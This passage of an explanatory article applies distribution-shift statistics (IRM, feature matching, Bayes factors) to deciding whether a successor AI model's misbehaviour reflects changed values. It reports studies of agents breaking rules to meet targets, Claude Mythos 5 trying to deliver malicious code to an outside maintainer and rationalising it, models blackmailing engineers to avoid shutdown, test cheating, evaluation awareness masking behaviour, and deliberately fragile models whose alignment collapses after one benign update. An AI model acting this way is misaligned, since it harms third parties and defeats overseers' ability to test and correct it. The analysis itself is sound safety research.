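Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many training environments IRM needs. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation varies for d "environmental" features. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the stable ones when there are more than d environments, apart from unusual coincidences. With d or fewer, there is generally a predictor that uses environmental features, satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training error than the predictor that uses only the stable features, so IRM selects it.

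For example, suppose photographs have two background features, each equally noisy everywhere. In one country, cows average 2 on the first feature and 1 on the second. In another, they average 1 and 2. Camels average the negatives of these numbers in each country. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum looks invariant because it averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. In a country where cows averaged −1 and −2, a classifier based on the sum would usually be wrong. Training data from a third country where cows averaged 2 and 2 would have ruled the sum out. But real photographs may have thousands of background features, and ruling out all such combinations could take thousands of environments, which few developers have.

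For nonlinear networks, having many training environments does not by itself guarantee that IRMv1 succeeds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the stable features on nearly all the training data, but copies the ordinary model on inputs far from it. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of environmental features grows, so IRMv1 scores it almost the same as the right solution. In a distant environment where the correlations reverse, this predictor is wrong almost every time. The proof shows that such predictors exist, but not that training would find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible ones, ordinary training would probably do just as well.

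Kamath and colleagues found that IRM with the simplified penalty can do worse than ordinary training, even with unlimited data and only two yes-or-no inputs. In their version of the coloured digits, shape is misleading 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is misleading 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The exact form of IRM relies only on shape and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the form with the simplified penalty.

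The simplified penalty fails because it checks only whether scaling *all* the predictions would help. Suppose the two labels are coded as −1 and 1. When shape and colour both point to 1, the average label is 0.95 in the first training environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape points to 1 and colour to −1, the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. The faulty predictor gives 0.96 and 0.29 in these two cases, so it is too high in one and too low in the other. The errors offset each other exactly, so scaling would not help in either environment and the penalty is zero. Adding more training environments does not fix this if colour is misleading less than 28% of the time in all of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on such images, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

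They also found that exact invariance is fragile. In an example with three environments, they changed the error rates of shape and colour by at most half a percentage point, a change that sampling noise might cause. The strict form of the simplified method then had only one solution, which was to give the same neutral prediction for every input.

### Matching the inputs instead

The domain-adversarial networks described earlier try to make the feature distribution p(Φ(x)) the same in source and target, whereas IRM tries to make the relation between features and label the same. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) shows that the feature distributions can match perfectly even when the relation between features and label is completely different in source and target.

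In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is always right in both settings. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the feature distributions match perfectly. But the label is now 1 above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. Every classifier that uses these features is wrong about each value in exactly one of the two settings, so its two error rates add up to 100%. Matching the inputs has completely reversed p(y|Φ(x)) between source and target, and the reversal could not be detected from unlabelled target data.

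Matching features also causes errors whenever the label frequencies differ. If half of the source emails and three quarters of the target emails are spam, a classifier with perfectly matched features flags the same share of emails in both, so its source and target error rates must add up to at least 25%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower limit that also covers features that match only partly, though it is weaker in this example.

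In an experiment with domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images with different label frequencies, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few iterations and then slowly fell, even though source accuracy kept improving. This happened in all four pairings tested. The theory predicts this, but the experiment does not rule out other effects of training for too long.

### Benchmarks and recent work

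Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, ran the largest early comparison of these methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, and found that carefully implemented ordinary training performed as well as the best of the specialised methods. They also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because that choice depends on assumptions about how the new environment will differ.

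The result is limited evidence about concept shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes the images but probably not the right label for a given image. Those six datasets therefore contain mostly covariate shift, and a flexible model that has learned the right relation needs no special method to handle it.

Research since then has mostly refined the statistical methods for recorded variables. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives a probabilistic version of invariant prediction. *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (2026) looks for stable quantiles, such as the value that 90% of outcomes fall below, so it can use information that the average leaves out. These refinements keep the central assumption that nothing intervenes directly on the outcome's mechanism, which *Convex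 Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) still requires.

Progress on learned features is harder to see. The coloured digits are still used as a test, and *FML-bench* (2026) uses them in a task where AI research agents try to improve on ordinary training. Cheng et al. (2026) write in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that IRM and its relatives were designed mainly for classifying images and tables, and that none had been adapted to fine-tuning generative language models. For now, testing a few well-chosen variables seems to give much better evidence of a stable relation than training a network with an invariance penalty.

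### From the observed environments to a new one

Even a perfect test would establish invariance only across the environments in the data. That invariance is guaranteed to extend to a new environment only if everything relevant that was constant across the observed environments is the same in the new one. At the first two clinics, the risk of Lyme disease given a bite and joint pain is the same because joint pain is equally common among patients without the disease. At the third clinic that frequency is different, so the risk is different too. The risk given a bite alone is the same at all three clinics, but only because the same share of ticks carries the bacterium near each of them. At a fourth clinic where more ticks carry it, the risk after a bite might be 40%.

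Kamath and colleagues describe one case in which the inference to new environments is valid. Suppose that environments differ only in a few numbers, such as how often the colour is misleading, and that inputs and outcomes take finitely many values. If every probability is an analytic function of those numbers, almost any two environments are enough to find the features that are invariant in all of them. Polynomials, for example, are analytic, and their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. If the probabilities are only continuous, even infinitely many environments may not be enough, because the relation could begin to change just outside the range they cover. The first two clinics differ only in how common bites are, so the result would apply to other clinics that differ in the same way, but not to the third clinic.

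Another approach gives up on guarantees for every possible environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls such guarantees impossible and instead aims for a model that performs well in most environments. It treats environments as random draws from a larger population, such as all the hospitals that might use a model. We can then calculate how much evidence a given number of environments provides. If a relation held in all of ten randomly chosen hospitals, we could be 95% confident only that it fails in fewer than about 26% of hospitals. To lower that figure to 5%, the relation would have to hold in all of 59 randomly chosen hospitals.

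The calculation applies only if the next hospital comes from the same population as the others, so it does not apply if that hospital has just introduced a treatment that none of the others used. The same problem arises when we treat successive AI models as environments, because a developer can change something in the newest model that was the same in all its predecessors.

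## Changed values or changed circumstances when one AI model replaces another

Suppose a developer replaces one AI model with another, and users start to report a kind of misbehaviour that used to be rare. The new model may respond differently to the same requests, or people may be using it for new kinds of work in which the old model would have misbehaved too.

The definitions of covariate and concept shift apply here if we translate the terms. The input x is the situation a model is in, including its instructions, its tools and everything it has done so far. The outcome y is the action it takes. The domain indicator D is the model version, with D = 0 for the predecessor and D = 1 for the successor. How often a version takes some unwanted action is then

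Σ_x p(x|D) p(unwanted action|x, D)

If only p(x|D) differs between the versions, the circumstances have changed but the responses to them have not. If p(y|x, D) differs, the responses to the same circumstances have changed. This applies the statistical distinction to AI models, and the safety studies below describe their results in other terms.

Comparing two models is easier in one way than comparing hospitals, because a researcher can send exactly the same prompts to both models as many times as necessary. For those prompts, the overlap is complete and p(x) is the same by design. Shah and Peters's theorem about continuous inputs doesn't prevent the comparison either, because the inputs match exactly. Researchers can therefore use data to determine whether two models behave differently on a given set of prompts.

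Replacing one AI model with another is, strictly speaking, almost always a concept shift, because two different networks will hardly ever give the same probability to every action in every situation. "Changed values" is a much narrower claim. Responses can also change because the new model is more capable, refuses less often or is better at recognising tests. The developer may also have changed other things under the same version label, such as hidden instructions or filters that block some outputs. Comparing the two models on the same prompts therefore measures how behaviour changed on those prompts, but not why it changed or how far the change extends to other prompts.

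### An old goal in new levels

Changed circumstances can look just like changed values. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

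Nobody had retrained the agent, so p(y|x) was unchanged and only the levels were new. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the far right" required the same actions, so no amount of data from those levels could identify which goal the agent had learned.

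The same may be true of a successor that misbehaves in situations its predecessor never encountered. The simplest check is to run the predecessor in those situations too, if the developer still has it.

### A new answer to old questions

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), who had earlier proposed sparse joint shift, asked the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they reported that accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The prompts were the same for both versions but too narrow to show what had changed.

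Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all the numbers in the test were prime, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite". When they tried composite numbers, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". The change in behaviour was real, but a test containing only primes can't distinguish losing an ability from switching to a different default answer.

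Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composites, and the fall in accuracy shrank to 33 points, from 84% to 51%. The June version therefore did hardly better than a model that always answered "no", which would score 50% on this test. The March version's 84% suggests that it had some real ability, more than Narayanan and Kapoor's test had indicated.

### Predecessors and successors on the same tasks

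Safety researchers have since made paired comparisons across many model families. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 simulated workplace tasks in which a performance target conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and the agent can edit the other patients' lab results. Each task has one version with an explicit order to reach the target and another that only makes clear how much depends on reaching it, so each model has up to 80 valid runs. A panel of AI models judges whether the agent intentionally broke a rule.

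The benchmark first appeared in December 2025, and its updated results include models from 2026. The table gives the share of runs in which each model broke a rule:

| Family | Versions | Predecessor | Successor | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 4.1, 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 5.1, 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen, small (Alibaba) | 3-30B, 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
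| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 0905, 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 4.5, 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GLM (Zhipu) | 4.6, 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M (MiniMax) | 2, 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen, large (Alibaba) | 3-Max, 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro (Google) | 3.0, 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

The successor did better in five families and worse in four, but only the rises for Grok and GPT are too large to be sampling noise. The average severity of the violations did fall by more than noise would explain for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The results show no general trend in either direction, but they are good evidence that a new version can be worse than the old one. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark does not support causal claims about training or estimates of how often such violations happen in real use.

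Their results also show how much circumstances matter. Two of the tasks involve almost the same work of checking whether experimental data meet a statistical threshold and then writing a report. The models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. Each figure comes from only about two dozen runs, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

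Suppose a single model had these two rates, and journal submissions grew from 10% of its work to 50%, with grant renewals making up the rest. Its overall violation rate would rise from 11% to 36%, a bigger increase than any in the table, even though the model stayed the same.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models, and later their successors, with 726 prompts written to draw out harmful answers. They report that the prompts succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models, and slightly less often against the newer Pixtral and Qwen models (from Mistral and Alibaba). The directions of these changes are more trustworthy than the sizes, because the sizes they state do not match their own success rates. For example, they put the rise for GPT at 8%, but their rates go from about 5% for GPT-4o to about 27% for GPT-5. The rates for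 Qwen hardly changed.

In this study, a panel of 17 people rated the older models' answers and a panel of 12 rated the newer models' answers, so the measurement of y may have changed along with the models. But a stricter second panel would have raised the rates for all four families, so it cannot explain why Pixtral's rate fell.

Refusals further complicate the comparison. The newer GPT and Claude models gave fewer outright refusals, which always count as harmless in the ratings. Training a model to refuse fewer reasonable requests could raise its rate of harmful answers as a side effect. Ford and colleagues had access to the models only through the companies' public interfaces, had no information about the models' training or the filters around them, and say they cannot attribute the differences to particular causes.

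### UK AISI's investigation of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has gone further in trying to explain why versions differ. Its investigation followed a July 2026 incident in a hacking test where models have to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected to the test.

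UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual safeguards against misuse for hacking were off. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. In its first account of the incident, UK AISI noted that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it tested, and advised caution in interpreting what happened.

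*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how common such behaviour is by running eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. In each, the model gets a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far it went towards attacking an outsider. The stages run from investigating a third party to trying to deliver malicious code to them, the final unsanctioned step. Another AI model ran the simulation, so nothing reached the real internet.

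The researchers also read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, for the reasons they gave when they stopped short:

| Model | Runs that reached the final step | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
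| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The Claude models belong to two product lines, and the rate fell within each, from 8% to 1% to 0% in the Opus line and from 60% to 0.3% in the Mythos line. The rise from 8% to 60% is between an Opus model and a more capable Mythos model, so it is not a simple case of one version replacing another.

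### Why the rate rose

To reach the final step, a model has to be both inclined to take it and able to get that far. Suppose Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are each inclined to take the step in 80% of runs, but Opus 4.8 can get past the obstacles only 10% of the time and Mythos 5 can do so 75% of the time. The rates are then 8% and 60%, as AISI measured. They would be the same if both models could get past the obstacles 80% of the time, but Opus 4.8 were inclined to take the step in 10% of runs and Mythos 5 in 75%. It is therefore impossible to tell from the two rates alone whether ability or inclination changed.

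The stated reasons for stopping are some evidence that ability played a part. When Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical barriers. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this might partly explain why rates rose with capability, from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and across the three GPT models.

The 0% rate in the table is more reassuring for Opus 5.5 than for GPT-5.5. According to its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of obstacles, and its more capable successors reached the final step in 7% and 32% of runs.

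Part of the rise may come from the test itself. Opus 4.8 often ran into the limit on how much text it could process, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that its rate might have been higher in longer runs. In a separate analysis of cheating in hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model cheated some of the time, but that more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. It concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal. Cheating on a test differs from attacking an outsider, so this is only indirect evidence about what caused the rise.

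As with the hospitals, the kind of shift depends on what we count as the input. If x is the prompt at the start of a run, the rise is a concept shift whatever caused it. If x is the situation at each step, including the obstacles the model has already got past, some of the rise may be a covariate shift. Mythos 5 may have reached more situations in which the final step was possible, and Opus 4.8 might have taken that step in those situations too. Researchers can separate the two explanations by starting both models from the same late point in a run.

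### Did Mythos 5 misread its circumstances?

Another of AISI's experiments starts late in a run. During the July incident, Mythos 5 had described the software's maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated character. If the model attacked because it was mistaken about its circumstances, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues condensed the record of the incident, up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, into a summary like those long-running agents routinely make to save space. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. In other runs, they asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

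With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that it would be. But even with all 16, the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 31%). The instruction greatly reduced the attacks. Evidence about who would be harmed had no detectable effect, so a simple factual mistake is a poor explanation for the attack.

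The model's own justifications also support this. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary errors would probably have favoured both conclusions. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it arose because training favoured completing tasks. They say their evidence for that cause is indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

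These results also make it risky to ask the old and new models about their values to find out whether those values have changed. A question about an attack is a different input from a task that offers the chance to carry one out, so a model's response to one may not predict its response to the other. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on their workplace tasks. Each model, when asked to judge its own rule-breaking runs, rated between 61% and 96% of them as unethical. A successor could therefore give better answers about right and wrong than its predecessor without acting any better.

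### Why the rate fell

Lower ability does not explain why the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, its report on the model's abilities and risks, says that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says that Opus 5.5 in turn matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1.

The two main remaining explanations are that the newer models are better aligned or that they are better at recognising when their behaviour is being tested. Anthropic's assessment suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed to the decrease, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues write that they "cannot confidently attribute the decrease" to better alignment, because awareness of being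 tested rose substantially at the same time.

Both readings could be true, since training may have been only part of the cause. Anthropic knows how it trained the models and AISI does not, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer.

AISI's experiment with the edited summary gives another reason for caution. Six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people; the seventh, Opus 5.5, did not continue. The six included Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had rates of 1% and 0.3% in the 100 scenarios.

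Mythos 5.1 very rarely reached the final step in its own runs, but it often continued an attack that another model had already begun. Much of the old behaviour therefore seems to remain in the new model on those inputs. The summary came from a Mythos 5 run, and Mythos 5.1 might seldom reach that position on its own. But developers do let one agent take over another's unfinished work, and the near-zero rate from the 100 scenarios would poorly predict what happens then.

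### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test of its behaviour. It matters here because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test. Both figures were much higher for the later Claude models.

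A model that treats the people in a scenario as simulated may act more freely than it would towards real people, in which case the test will overstate the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The rise from 0% to 32% across the GPT models might therefore be partly due to models treating the scenario as simulated.

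However, Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes in its reasoning that nothing is real.

In statistical terms, evaluation awareness is an unrecorded variable, like the hidden groups in the earlier section on recorded variables. The rate in a test can therefore fall because the model behaves better at a given level of awareness, or because awareness has become more common. We can work out how common it would have to be to explain the whole fall. Suppose that a model never takes the final step when it recognises a test, and that Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs. Its rate in the other runs was then about 61%. If Mythos 5.1 had the same inclination, its overall rate would be:

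| Share of runs in which the model recognises the test | Rate of the final step |
|---|---|
| 2% | 60% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 6% |
| 99.5% | 0.3% |

On these assumptions, awareness of the test explains the whole fall only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in nearly every run. That is unlikely, so there was probably some real improvement in these scenarios. But such frequent recognition is possible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and in almost nine out of ten runs GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was in a kind of simulation.

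Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity, without relying on what the model writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects Anthropic's figures from such a method. Recognition of a test appeared to influence a specific choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, a later model.

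If the 35% figure for Mythos 5.1 also held in AISI's scenarios, awareness alone would have reduced the rate only to about 40%. But the 35% comes from Anthropic's own behavioural audits, and a model may recognise some tests much more easily than others.

These scores measure how often awareness seems to matter, but not how it changes the model's behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of that change. A model has what cheema calls evaluation invariance if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Its test results could then be trusted even if it recognised every test. Anthropic asks for this property in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

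To measure it, researchers would have to vary the model's recognition of a test while keeping the task the same. Without such an experiment, AISI's 0.3% is compatible with two different successors. One has the same inclination as Mythos 5 but recognises the test 99.5% of the time, and it would take the final step about 61% of the time in similar situations where it did not think it was being tested. The other takes the final step in 0.3% of runs whether or not it recognises a test.

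## Whether an alignment fix still works on the new model

An alignment fix is a change in training or safeguards that a developer makes to stop some unwanted behaviour. When a successor replaces the model, the developer has to decide whether to reuse the fix or redo it. Suppose an office assistant sometimes deleted files without permission, and its developer stopped this by training it on examples of office work in which it asked first. The successor may then:

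- get new tasks within the range of the fix, such as sorting invoices instead of contracts, and respond as the predecessor would have
- get new tasks outside that range, such as managing a company's servers
- respond differently to the same office tasks.

The moves to other office work and to server work are both covariate shifts, but only the move to other office work supports reusing the fix. Finding a covariate shift is therefore not enough to justify reuse.

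Suppose the fix cut the rate of unauthorised deletions from 10% to 0.1% on office tasks and had no effect elsewhere. If 2% of the assistant's work is outside the office range, the overall rate is 0.3%. If server work raises that share to 30%, the overall rate is 3.1%, even though the model responds to every task exactly as before.

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had a similar problem. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of their safety training consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chat. But in fictional scenarios where the Claude 4 models acted on their own with tools, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers think this happened mainly because the safety training included so little tool use, rather than because training had rewarded bad behaviour.

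A fix's success on the cases it was built for doesn't reliably show how widely it works. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios similar to their test, with responses that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. Misbehaviour in the test fell from 22% to about 3%, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which the model advised a *user* facing an ethical dilemma worked as well on the test with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and did better on a broader audit. This suggests that a fix which teaches principles covers more situations, although the evidence comes from one company's models and audits.

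The successor can respond differently without the fix failing, so in the rest of this section "changed dispositions" means only that it responds to covered situations in a way that makes the fix fail. Even a fix designed for reuse can need adjusting. *SafeGene* (2026) presents a safety adapter, a small add-on to a model's parameters, that developers can transfer between models with compatible architectures, but they need to recalibrate its strength in each layer for each model.

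### When both explanations fit the data

Suppose unauthorised deletions rise from 0.3% to 3% of tasks after the successor's release. New tasks outside the fix's range could cause this, and so could changed dispositions. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the data on the odds between the two explanations:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if dispositions have changed, divided by the probability of the data if only the tasks have changed. If both explanations predict a rate of 3%, the Bayes factor is 1 and, as with unlabelled data, a larger sample does not help. A developer who began with a 20% probability that dispositions had changed would still have a 20% probability after a million reports.

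A prior can still be based on evidence. A developer who made one small update has less reason to expect changed dispositions than one who trained a new model from scratch. Past replacements also offer some evidence. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, two of nine successors broke rules clearly more often than their predecessors on the same tasks. A prior of 20% is therefore plausible, though nine model families are a small sample and a worse result on one benchmark doesn't necessarily mean that a particular fix was undone.

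### Weighing the costs of a mistake

Suppose redoing the fix incurs a loss of 5 units and wrongly reusing it incurs a loss of 100. If the probability that the new model's dispositions have changed is p, reusing the fix has an expected loss of 100p, which is below 5 only if p is below 5%. If p is 20%, the expected loss is 20, so the developer should redo the fix.

A test can change this decision. Suppose it detects changed dispositions 90% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time:

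| Dispositions | Prior probability | Chance of passing | Probability of this case and a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Unchanged | 80% | 95% | 76% |

If the test passes, the probability that the dispositions changed is 2/78, or 2.6%, so the developer should reuse the fix. If the test fails, the developer should redo the fix. The average loss under this policy is 3.1 units, not counting the test itself, compared with 5 for always redoing the fix, so the test is worth running if it adds less than 1.9 units.

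Now suppose the successor recognises the test and behaves well because of it, so the detection rate falls to 30%. After a pass, the probability that the fix no longer works is 14/90, or about 16%, and the developer should still redo the fix. The test has no value here because a fail would lead to the same decision. A pass would justify reusing the fix only if the detection rate were above 80%.

The prior matters just as much. If the developer had started with a prior of 50%, even a pass on the better test would leave a probability of 9.5%, which is too high for reuse.

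Some harms are hard to price. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) presents a framework for deciding how to deploy language models. It sets hard limits on the probability of severe failures instead of weighing those failures against savings. If the limit on the probability of changed dispositions were 1%, a remaining probability of 2.6% would be too high, however much it cost to redo the fix.

It is also tempting to count the predecessor's good record in the successor's favour. Engineers face the same temptation when they replace safety-critical software, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculate how far the old record can support the new system before any testing. If the old system fails on a known share f of demands, and an assessor has confidence c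 that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate could be as high as

1 − (1 − f)c

With f = 0.1% and c = 99%, this is about 1.1%, eleven times the old rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the new system is worse, because the assumptions don't limit how much worse it could be.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that using the old system's record as the prior for the new one gives overoptimistic results after successful tests, even if the new system is certainly better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 1% of demands, and the new one is equally likely to be perfect or to fail on 0.3%. After 300 tests without a failure, the old prior gives an expected failure rate of 0.05%, but the correct figure is 0.09%. The difference arises because tests are more likely to miss rarer failures. 300 tests would probably have revealed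 a 1% failure rate, but there is a 41% chance that they would miss a 0.3% rate.

### Why a pass before an update does not carry over

Many successors are predecessors with further training. If the predecessor passed every test, we might hope that a small, harmless update would leave its good behaviour intact. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no amount of testing before the update can guarantee this. They start with a set O of undesirable pairs, each made up of a prompt and a response that the model should not give to it. They then define two kinds of alignment:

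- A model is *statically O-aligned* if it gives none of these responses to their prompts.
- A model is *V-robust O-aligned* if it remains O-aligned after one step of training on a dataset V, whatever the size of the step.

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. According to the theorem, under mild conditions, static alignment does not imply robust alignment, and no black-box test can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries. This holds for any choice of O and V that contains at least one example, so it applies even when the update is benign and unrelated to the unwanted behaviour.

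The theorem is another non-identifiability result. Networks with different parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can produce exactly the same outputs. But the effect of a training step depends on the parameters themselves, so two models can answer every prompt identically and still respond differently to the same training. Bakman and colleagues also prove that the amount of misbehaviour that can stay hidden in this way may grow in proportion to the number of a model's hidden parameters.

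To find out whether this can happen in language models, they deliberately built fragile versions of two small open models, which behaved well until one training step on 32 ordinary examples of following instructions. The table gives the share of responses to a set of harmful requests that an automated judge rated safe, for Llama 3.2 3B:

| Stage | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 97.5% | 95.4% |
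| After the original 32 examples | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| After other examples from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| After examples from a different instruction collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| After maths problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The original update also cut the fragile model's accuracy on trivia questions from 55% to 6%, and made it output information it had appeared to forget. The effect was much weaker after an update on maths problems, which differ greatly from the original examples.

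The researchers made these models fragile on purpose, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that this fragility commonly arises in standard training, though they think milder forms may. The ordinary model in the table hardly changed after any of the updates. Kutasov and colleagues also found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's intended character persisted through later reinforcement learning. These results do not justify assuming that fixes usually fail after an update, but a developer cannot use the old model's test results to rule out a failure.

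The theorem does not apply to tests of the successor after the update. In this experiment, the safety questions that the fragile model passed before the update would have exposed the problem immediately after it.

### A gate for replacing models

Developers could also use an automatic gate that blocks risky replacements. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, propose one for predictive models. In their example, developers update one hospital's medical imaging model with data from another hospital's new scanners, which should not make the model worse for the first hospital's patients.

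They bound the change in the average loss on the source data when the new model replaces the old one:

|change in loss| ≤ G_old + G_new + D + C

G_old and G_new are the differences between each model's loss on its training sample and its expected loss on new data from the same setting. D is the difference between the two models' losses on their own training samples, and it depends partly on how much the models' outputs differ on the same inputs. C is the change in the new model's loss caused by the difference in inputs between the two settings. It is at most the model's sensitivity to its inputs times the transport distance between the two input distributions.

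The gate uses a simpler score based on how much the model and the inputs have changed. In a test with 20 candidate updates, a model trained on photographs was retrained on sketches. The score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the increase in loss on photographs, and at one threshold for harm it separated harmful from harmless updates perfectly. A simple measure of the models' confidence did almost as well, with a correlation of −0.87 and a score of 0.98 out of 1 for separating the updates.

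TRACE assumes covariate shift, so a developer cannot use it to check whether covariate shift occurred. Here y is the correct label, not the model's response, and TRACE assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same. Anjidani and colleagues state that they have no guarantees for label shift or concept shift. For an alignment fix, the corresponding assumption is that the same behaviour is still acceptable in the same situation. This will often be reasonable, and it allows the two models to respond differently.

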